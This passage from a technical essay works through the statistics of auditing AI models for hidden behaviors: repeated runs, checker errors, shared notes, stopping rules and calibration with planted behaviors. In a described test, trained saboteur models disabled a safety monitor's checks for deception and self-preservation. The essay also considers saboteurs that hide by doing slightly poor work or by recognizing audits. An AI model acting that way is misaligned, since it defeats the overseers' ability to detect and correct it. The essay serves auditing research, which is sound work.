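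The first report in a search is also less believable the later it comes. Suppose there is an even chance that the model has a hidden behavior, and each run has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists and a 2% chance of making a false report. A report from the first run is true 71% of the time. If the first 30 runs report nothing and the next one does, that report is true 16% of the time, because a real behavior would probably have turned up earlier.

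*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming problems. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, and on hard ones a program that passes the tests is more likely to have a hidden bug. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if the attempts were free. An auditor has more freedom to make extra attempts, because a person can check a report before anyone acts on it.

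How much a check helps depends on how many of the reports are true to begin with. Let π be the share of reports that are true, v the chance that the checker accepts a true report, and f the chance that it accepts a false one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted report is true is

πv / (πv + (1 − π)f)

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of reports are true (π) and the checker accepts 90% of true reports (v) and 1% of false ones (f). Out of 10,000 reports, it accepts 90 true ones and 99 false ones, so 48% of accepted reports are true. Accepting every true report would raise this only to 50%. Cutting f to 0.1% instead would raise it to 90%. If 3.6% of reports were true, as in the AuditBench estimate, 77% of the reports accepted by the original checker would be true.

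If the auditor has to settle on one report, the checker's mistakes put a ceiling on success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact formula for choosing at random among accepted answers. Let a be the chance that a run produces a correct report and the checker accepts it, and s the chance that the checker accepts whatever the run produces. After N runs, the chance of choosing a correct report is

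(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose each run submits one report, which is correct with probability 0.1, and the checker accepts 90% of correct reports. If the checker also accepts 10% of false reports, 30 runs lead to the right choice 50% of the time, and no number of runs can raise that rate above 50%. If it accepts only 1% of false reports, 30 runs lead to the right choice 87% of the time.

### Can more checks make up for a weak one?

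If two checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a false report, both will accept it once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they always make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading language models from different companies to judge which of two answers was better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For two judges that each err 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that both err on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

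Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so the low correlation doesn't make one a useful second checker. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

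Asking one checker repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes its random mistakes but makes its consistent ones more frequent. If a checker accepts a convincing false report 80% of the time, a majority of three calls accepts it 90% of the time. Iyengar shows that, given enough runs, repeated checking lowers the share of accepted reports that are true whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with real judges on a set of math problems but not on a set of graduate science questions. On the math problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

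The chance of accepting at least one false report is at most the sum of the chances at each check, so an auditor can calculate an upper limit without knowing how the errors are related. To keep that sum below 5% over 400 checks, each check needs a false-acceptance rate below 0.0125%, which is hard for a language model to achieve.

### Should the auditor wait until two runs agree?

An auditor might act only on claims that appear in the reports of two separate runs. This somewhat lowers the chance of detecting a hidden behavior, as the table shows for 30 independent runs.

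| Detection probability of one run | At least one run finds it | At least two runs find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 4% |

The loss is worst for behaviors that are hard to find. Even at p = 0.1, an auditor who requires two runs to agree needs 46 runs for a 95% chance of detection, instead of 29.

The benefit to the auditor depends on how false reports arise. If each run has a 2% chance of making a false report, 30 runs on a clean model produce at least one 45% of the time. If each false report is equally likely to name any of 50 behaviors, at least two runs make the same false claim only about 0.3% of the time. This rises to 12% if false reports always name the same behavior.

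Both figures still depend on the runs being independent. The agreement rule protects against chance errors but not against misreadings that runs share. Suppose that 5% of clean models have a harmless quirk that half of all runs misread in the same way. For each of these models, at least two of the 30 runs will almost certainly agree on the misreading, so the auditor will wrongly accuse at least 5% of clean models.

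Following up each report with a new run that tests its specific claim is a better use of the budget. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right hypothesis. Suppose a follow-up confirms a true report 80% of the time. Thirty runs at p = 0.1 would then produce a confirmed finding 92% of the time and need about four follow-ups, for a total of 34 runs. The agreement rule succeeds 87% of the time with the same total. If a follow-up wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, a clean model gets a confirmed false report 3% of the time.

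### What does a follow-up have to test?

The obvious way to check a reported behavior is to see whether it happens again. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 AuditBench transcripts for signs of behaviors that nobody had planted. Of the oddities it flagged, only the tendency to write the user's next message was reproducible, and that came from the error in the training data. When the researchers sampled the affected models about 17,000 more times, the other oddities reappeared in under 1% of replies. They were probably chance outputs, and an auditor who had reported each one would have wasted a lot of reviewing time.

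But a rare behavior can still be serious, like the sabotage that Treutlein and colleagues studied. If a behavior appears in one reply out of 200, an auditor who repeats the prompt 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. The auditor should therefore repeat a prompt far more often when the transcript shows sabotage than when it shows a strange joke.

An agent can reproduce a behavior without understanding it. Agents that mistook a model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy could have repeated the conversation and seen the same enthusiasm. A good follow-up test would distinguish the two explanations, for example by checking whether the model also agrees with a user who is plainly wrong.

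For the same reason, a confession is weak evidence. Under honesty steering, AuditBench models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agents noticed the difference between the steered and unsteered answers and followed false leads, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering the model again might well produce the same admission, so the follow-up should look for the behavior itself in an unsteered model.

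The auditor can also run the same test on models believed to be clean. In the game that Treutlein and colleagues played, the human auditor accused neither of the two benign models. That is encouraging, but the false-accusation rate could still be as high as 78%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of runs on clean models produce a false report, the auditor needs at least 149 such runs, all without a false report. Those runs should cover several models, since a quirk in one could affect every run on it.

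### Paying for review

If a run costs $10 and produces 0.4 reports on average, and each report costs $50 to review, the average total cost per run is 10 + 0.4 × 50 = $30. A budget of $3,000 then buys 100 runs instead of 300, which lowers the chance of detecting a behavior with p = 0.01 from 95% to 63%.

A cheap filter can recover much of the difference. Suppose an automated check costs $1 per report and sends the reviewer 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. A run then costs about $12.80, so the budget covers 234 runs, more than twice as many as without the filter. The chance that a true report reaches the reviewer is 88%.

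Without a quick way to review transcripts, a broad search leaves much of the work to people. The breadth-first agent found seven of ten planted behaviors only by leaving many transcripts for a person to read. Anthropic also used the agent to assess Claude 4 before release, and it brought out behaviors that the company later described in the model's system card. The seven-in-ten figure excludes the hours of reading, so an auditor can't compare it directly with the success rate of an agent that submits ten short guesses.

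Finding possible flaws can take far less work than confirming them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, five models audited 50 benchmark tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. On another benchmark, the method flagged 114 likely flaws in 200 completed tasks. When the paper appeared, that benchmark's maintainers had confirmed only some of them and were still reviewing the rest.

Once reports arrive faster than people can check them, more runs only lengthen the queue. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of three stages that can handle 100, 30 and 10 cases per second. Together they complete at most 10 per second, and speeding up either of the faster stages doesn't raise that limit. An auditor with one reviewer and a long queue should spend the next dollar on filtering reports or adding another reviewer.

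The best split between runs and checks depends on the agent, the checker and the budget, so it is worth measuring. Iyengar fits the success formula to a small pilot with known answers, then uses it to choose the number of attempts and checks. On math, science and programming tasks, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Nobody has tried the method on audits, but a pilot on planted behaviors would supply the data it needs.

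### Should runs share clues?

So far every run has started without information from the others. Sharing reports could prevent two runs from trying the same thing and would let a later run investigate something odd that an earlier run found but didn't explain.

The closest test is in AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of Petri's most suspicious transcripts. With the summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that almost never came up in default runs. Reading the summaries didn't count toward the agent's token limit, so it evidently relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

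The usefulness of clues also depends on their source. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target chances to commit high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with a concern for animal welfare. On the target models easiest to audit, Petri's summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

Language models may be especially prone to following one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of AI agents recommend unfamiliar songs, either with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. The agents that saw the counts concentrated their recommendations on a few songs, with less and less regard for the songs' own appeal. They generally herded far more than people had in a similar experiment and were less able to correct themselves. In an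 audit, ten later runs could all build on one run's mistaken claim, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the claim is true. This is the strongest reason to keep at least some runs isolated.

Sharing also doesn't reliably prevent duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that shared notes while rewriting software. Within 13 minutes, two of them had built the same two features, because the notes showed finished work but didn't reliably show what another agent was about to try. Assigning each run its own topic at the start avoids this without any sharing.

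Notes about failures need particular care because a later run that reads "nothing found here" may rule out the topic too early. If there is a 50% chance that a behavior lies in some topic, one failed run at p = 0.1 lowers that chance only to 47%.

Sharing evidence between runs is safer than sharing conclusions. For *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) had 417 people play a detective game in networks of 16, searching for clues about an imaginary terrorist attack. In networks made up of tight clusters, players found fewer duplicate facts, but they also copied their neighbors' theories more often and produced fewer different theories. The clustered networks still solved the most problems, but an auditing agent needs new theories more than these players did, because misreading good evidence is one of its common failures. The auditor can pass on the transcript of a strange reply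 without the first agent's explanation.

### Isolated runs, shared notes or a mix

The auditor can keep all runs isolated and pool their reports at the end, as Anthropic did when its success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Alternatively, the auditor can work in rounds, with the runs in each round reading notes from the previous one. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a research system of this kind, in which parallel workers exchange conclusions only between cycles. The system can also clear the workers' accumulated notes at intervals so that old ideas don't bias new work.

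A simple model shows when reading notes from earlier runs helps. Suppose the auditor has 20 runs and an isolated run finds the behavior with probability 0.1. The first ten runs are isolated. If they all fail, their notes may contain a real lead or may be misleading. A run that reads the notes succeeds with probability 0.3 if they contain a real lead and 0.03 if they are misleading. The table gives the overall chance of detection if none, all or half of the last ten runs read the notes.

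| Chance that the notes contain a real lead | No run reads them | All ten read them | Five read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| 50% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% | 94% |

Sharing notes with every run helps only if the notes contain a real lead more than about 55% of the time. Sharing them with half of the runs gets nearly all of the benefit when the notes are good and avoids most of the damage when they are bad. The numbers are invented, but the advantage of a mix doesn't depend on their exact values, because the five isolated runs can still succeed when the notes mislead the others.

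Experiments with research agents that improve a program or a training method provide some evidence on rounds. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one agent, four isolated agents, and a team of four that could see one another's work, all with the same budget. Three times during the search, the team discarded all its history except the best solution so far. Averaged over four tasks, the team finished 10% ahead of the isolated agents and 22% ahead of the single agent.

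Starting afresh probably mattered more than sharing. Tan and colleagues took searches that had stalled on one of the tasks and compared continuing them with starting afresh from the best solution. Continuing improved the score by less than 2% in every setup. Starting afresh improved it by 7.0% for isolated agents and 9.2% for the team, at little more than half the cost. With three repetitions each, the difference between 7.0% and 9.2% is well within the noise. *AgentDiscover* (2026) likewise reports that four agents sharing a database found good solutions sooner than one agent, but not at a lower cost.

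All these tasks have a score, so the best solution an agent inherits really is better than the rest. An auditor has no such score, and the most promising report may be false. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, calls this danger a contamination trap, in which false findings pass the check and lead later searches to repeat the same errors. An auditor who works in rounds should therefore carry forward only evidence that a fresh run has reproduced, and give each round's agents no other history.

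## What can the auditor conclude when no run finds anything?

Many audits end without a confirmed finding. This is some evidence that the target model has no hidden behavior, and it is stronger evidence when the runs were more likely to find such a behavior if one existed.

### Updating after a failed search

Let w be the auditor's prior chance that the behavior exists, and M the chance that every run misses it if it does. If we set false reports aside, a model without the behavior never produces a finding. Bayes' rule then gives

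chance that the behavior still exists = wM / (wM + 1 − w)

In terms of odds, a failed search multiplies the prior odds by M.

Suppose the prior chance that the hidden behavior exists is 20%, a single run finds it 10% of the time on average, and 30 runs find nothing. The table uses the three models of repeated runs from earlier sections, with the same parameters.

| Model of the runs | Chance that 30 runs all miss | Behavior exists, after 10 failures | After 30 | After 100 |
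|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 4% | 8.0% | 1.0% | under 0.001% |
| Beta distribution | 25% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Unreachable share | 47% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

After ten failures, the three models produce similar estimates. After thirty, the highest estimate is ten times the lowest, and the gap widens with more runs. Under the Beta distribution, it takes about 260 failures to reach the 1% that independent runs give after 30. With an unreachable share, the chance never falls below about 10.6%. If an auditor wrongly assumes independence, even running more than three times as many searches would not correct the error, and a finite pilot may not provide enough data to determine which model is right.

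An auditor who can't choose between the three models can give each a weight of one third. After 30 runs that find nothing, the chance that the behavior exists is then 6%. If it does exist, those failures raise the chance that the unreachable-share model is right from 33% to 62%, and lower the chance that the runs were independent from 33% to 6%.

The prior matters too. Starting from 50%, the three answers after 30 failures are 4%, 20% and 32%.

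### How searchers found Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and searchers failed to find the wreck for almost two years. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they used those failures to work out where to look next. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 equally likely points. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1.

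The chance of a miss was hard to estimate. In 2009, two ships had listened for the beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The ships' chance of hearing at least one beacon was 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 72% if they survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first and estimated the chance at 77%.

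Stone and colleagues were cautious about the other searches as well. They capped their estimates of sensor performance at 90%, because figures from manufacturers and operators had been too optimistic in the past. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris, and they assigned a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

Even 77% turned out to be too high for the beacons. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and a beacon recovered from it gave no signal when connected to a charged battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that both had failed. In 2011, a new search found the wreck within a week, in a high-probability part of that map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that searchers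 who had ruled out the area already covered would not have found it.

Stone and colleagues later wrote in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that they should have calculated the wreck's location and the state of the beacons together. This would have accounted for the possibility that the beacons had failed and the possibility that they were working but the ships might have missed them.

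By Stone and colleagues' figures, if the wreck is in the covered area and the beacons survive or fail together, the failed search raises the chance that the beacons are dead from 20% to 71%. Listening again, even with fresh batteries, would then have only a 26% chance of success, compared with the 90% they give for sonar. An auditor whose runs keep finding nothing should likewise become more doubtful both that the auditor configuration can find the behavior and that the behavior exists.

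### What a clean sample says about frequency

An auditor may also want to know how often a behavior could occur without having appeared in a sample. If it occurs in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations.

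If 300 conversations contain no example of a behavior, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 1%. A model that has a million conversations a day could still show the behavior in 10,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million conversations without an example.

The rule assumes that the judge reading the conversations would recognize the behavior. If the judge notices only half of the examples, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events.

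The limit also covers only prompts like those in the sample. Suppose 3,000 clean conversations give a limit of 0.1%, but 2% of real use involves tasks that the sample never included. The model could misbehave in every one of those tasks, so the limit for all use is about 2.1%. A larger sample of the same kind would not remove the extra two percentage points. The design effect applies here too, so 300 conversations based on 30 requests may carry little more information than 30 conversations.

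The auditor can conclude less if the target behaves differently when tested. If it recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in all of them, only about 15 of 300 conversations can reveal anything, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 18%. If it recognizes every test, the auditor learns nothing from the sample about real use.

An upper limit can be much higher than the best estimate. After 30 failed runs, the 95% upper limit on the detection probability is 9.5%, but under the Beta distribution the next run has only a 2.3% chance of finding a behavior that exists. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit to be conservative can have the opposite effect in later decisions, and that priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 30 failures, the next run's chance is 3.1% under one common neutral prior and 1.6% under another. The paper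 recommends stating a prior that reflects what is already known.

### When is another run worth its cost?

After n failed runs, let w_n be the updated chance that the behavior exists, and h_n the chance that the next run finds it if it does. The next run succeeds with probability w_n h_n. If finding the behavior is worth V and a run costs c, including the review of its report, the auditor should continue while

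w_n h_n V > c

The rule is based only on the next run, which is enough when the auditor repeats independent runs of the same configuration. Each failure lowers w_n and never raises h_n, so once a run isn't worth doing, no later run will be. The auditor can stop too early under this rule if each run uses notes from earlier ones, because a failed run may then make the next one more likely to succeed.

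Under the Beta distribution, h_n = 0.9/(9 + n), which falls from 10% at the start to 2.3% after 30 failures. The failures also make it less likely that the behavior exists, so the overall chance that the next run succeeds falls from 2% to 0.13%. Finding the behavior must therefore be worth more than 50 runs to justify the first run, and more than about 745 to justify the thirty-first.

The next table applies the rule to all three models.

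| Model of the runs | Stop if V = 1,000c | Behavior still exists | Stop if V = 10,000c | Behavior still exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | after 31 runs | 0.9% | after 53 runs | 0.09% |
| Beta distribution | after 37 runs | 5.0% | after 147 runs | 1.7% |
| Unreachable share | after 15 runs | 11.0% | after 26 runs | 10.6% |

With an unreachable share, the auditor stops earliest and has the most doubt left. The auditor stops because more runs of this kind would probably be useless, even though there is still a substantial chance that the model has the behavior. The number of failed runs alone doesn't show this difference, so the report should also give the remaining chance and the statistical model used to calculate it.

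Some searches at sea leave this judgment to the searcher. The Associated Press, in *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026), reports that Malaysia has extended its "no-find, no-fee" contract with the company Ocean Infinity to June 2027. The contract is for finding Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, and about 7,400 square kilometers of the planned area remain to be searched. Because the company bears the cost of failure, it has to weigh the chance of success against other uses of its equipment, some of which it had temporarily moved to other contracts. An auditor's cost c should also include the value of the findings that the same money could produce on another model.

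Maximizing findings per dollar can't replace the stopping rule, because an auditor who did so would always stop after the first run. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that when returns diminish, such a ratio favors doing as little work as possible.

The stopping rule applies to each configuration separately. In the earlier layered example, one configuration can find some behaviors that another can't. If the prior chance of the behavior is again 20% and 30 runs of one configuration have failed, another run of that configuration has about a 0.003% chance of success, but the first run of a new one has a 0.8% chance. Running the old configuration again is worthwhile only if finding the behavior is worth more than 36,000 runs, while trying the new one is worthwhile if finding it is worth more than 120.

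Preparing a new configuration also costs money. In this example, ten runs of it would have a 3.7% chance of finding the behavior. If finding the behavior is worth the cost of 1,000 runs, those ten runs are worth the cost of about 37 on average, so the auditor could spend up to the cost of about 27 runs on building and testing the new configuration. The auditor should stop the whole audit only when no affordable configuration is worth trying.

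### Calibrating the audit with planted behaviors

An auditor can measure M, the chance that an audit misses a hidden behavior, by planting behaviors in copies of a model and giving each copy the full audit. If audits of 30 runs each find 10 of 20 planted behaviors, M is about 0.5, and finding nothing in the real target lowers a 20% prior probability of a hidden behavior to 11%. The auditor doesn't need to model how runs fail together, because each copy gets the same number of runs as the real target.

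A strong conclusion requires many planted behaviors. If the audit finds all 20, M could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, which would leave a 3.4% chance that the target has the behavior. To justify putting that chance at 1%, the audit would have to find all of at least 73 different planted behaviors, and AuditBench has 14.

Software engineers proposed a similar use of planted errors in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife counts. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. In a program, someone adds t known errors before testing. If the tester finds s errors and c of them are known ones, the estimated total is

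N = st/c

In the report's example, a program has 80 original errors and 20 added ones. The tester finds 25 errors, of which 6 are added ones, so the estimated total is 25 × 20/6, or about 83. Subtracting the 20 added errors leaves an estimate of 63 original ones, which is 17 too low. If 5 of the 25 had been added errors, the estimate would have been exactly right. With 4, it would have been 25 too high.

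If an audit finds planted behaviors but no others, then s = c and the formula gives a total of t, implying that there are no original behaviors, even if the audit found only one of the 20 planted ones. The auditor should instead estimate M from the share of planted behaviors found, and then apply Bayes' rule.

The method also assumes that planted and original errors are equally easy to find. According to the 1977 report, some errors consistently resist discovery, which makes the estimate too low. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" but prefers a prediction with known weaknesses to a guess. In 2005, Andrews found that errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while errors made by automatic code changes were similar to real ones.

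There is some evidence that narrow training makes planted behaviors easier to find, at least for an auditor with access to the model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly trained models with their originals. The difference in internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text often revealed the subject of the training. An agent that saw these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well. An auditor who calibrates such a tool on narrowly trained models could greatly overestimate how well it works on a real target.

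How a hidden behavior was planted also affects how much an auditor can conclude from a failed run. With a 20% prior, one failed run lowers the probability of a hidden behavior to 11% if the target resembles the easiest group of AuditBench models, but only to 16% if it resembles the hardest.

A fair calibration also needs behaviors that weren't used to design the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviors. The final check should use other behaviors, preferably planted by people who didn't build the agent.

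### What catching overt saboteurs does and doesn't establish

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in January 2026 to check its own pre-release audit. In a blind game, a human auditor working with an auditing agent correctly classified three saboteurs and two benign models. To make the saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's internal code. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded its answers, removed the instructions and its private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained three models on the results. They also trained one of the three on invented documents that described the sabotage and gave a motive for it.

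The human auditor was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was trying to harm the company, and less than 50% confident for each of the benign models. In one incriminating transcript, Anthropic's safety monitor kept running out of memory. When asked to repair it, the saboteur changed the code so that the monitor no longer checked for deception or self-preservation.

Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the true detection rate for such models could be as low as 37%. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more opportunities to catch them. But the benign models behaved worse than released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

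The test provides little evidence about saboteurs that hide, because these three were not trained to conceal what they did. A more careful saboteur might do slightly poor work that looks like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then be convincing, and the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. A saboteur might also recognize the audit and behave well until it is released.

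Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is a saboteur, and that a saboteur would be as likely to hide as to act openly. If the audit catches every open saboteur and no hidden one, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.5%, and repeating the same audit would not lower it further.

### Can the auditor choose the next test after seeing the last?

Auditors often follow up suspicious results and stop when they have seen enough. This invalidates ordinary significance tests, which assume a plan fixed in advance. An auditor who tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject even a true claim.

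*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that allow this freedom. The auditor tests the claim that the model's success rate is at least q on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets against the claim, each time choosing a group and drawing a random case from it. If the auditor bets that the group's success rate is r, which is lower than q, a failure multiplies the money by (1 − r)/(1 − q) and a success multiplies it by r/q.

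With q = 0.83 and r = 0.6, each failure multiplies the money by 2.35 and each success multiplies it by 0.72. If the true success rate is 83%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. Ville's inequality therefore guarantees that, if the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, no matter which groups the auditor chooses or when the auditor stops. If the success rate in the chosen groups is 60%, the money typically reaches $20 after about 20 cases.

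Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on notes from those with low agreement. The claim being tested was that agreement was at least 83% in every category. The most adaptive version of the test rejected this claim more often, and after fewer notes, than every other method except one that was given the low-agreement categories in advance.

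The guarantee is weaker when the auditor finds nothing. Zhou and colleagues then test a different claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of m observations. Rejecting this claim means only that the model has passed this particular audit. They also prove that no valid test can give a useful pass before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a failing group with the remaining observations.

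Passing shows that the model is reliable in general only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. Even then, the proof applies only as the budget grows without limit. In the experiments, weaker strategies that fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed models that had a failing group. Those results were formally correct, since the strategies had found nothing.

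The experiments also considered only groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, so a pass does not rule out a hidden behavior triggered in one conversation out of 10,000. The auditor can include smaller groups, but then needs a strategy that can find them and a larger budget to make a pass meaningful.
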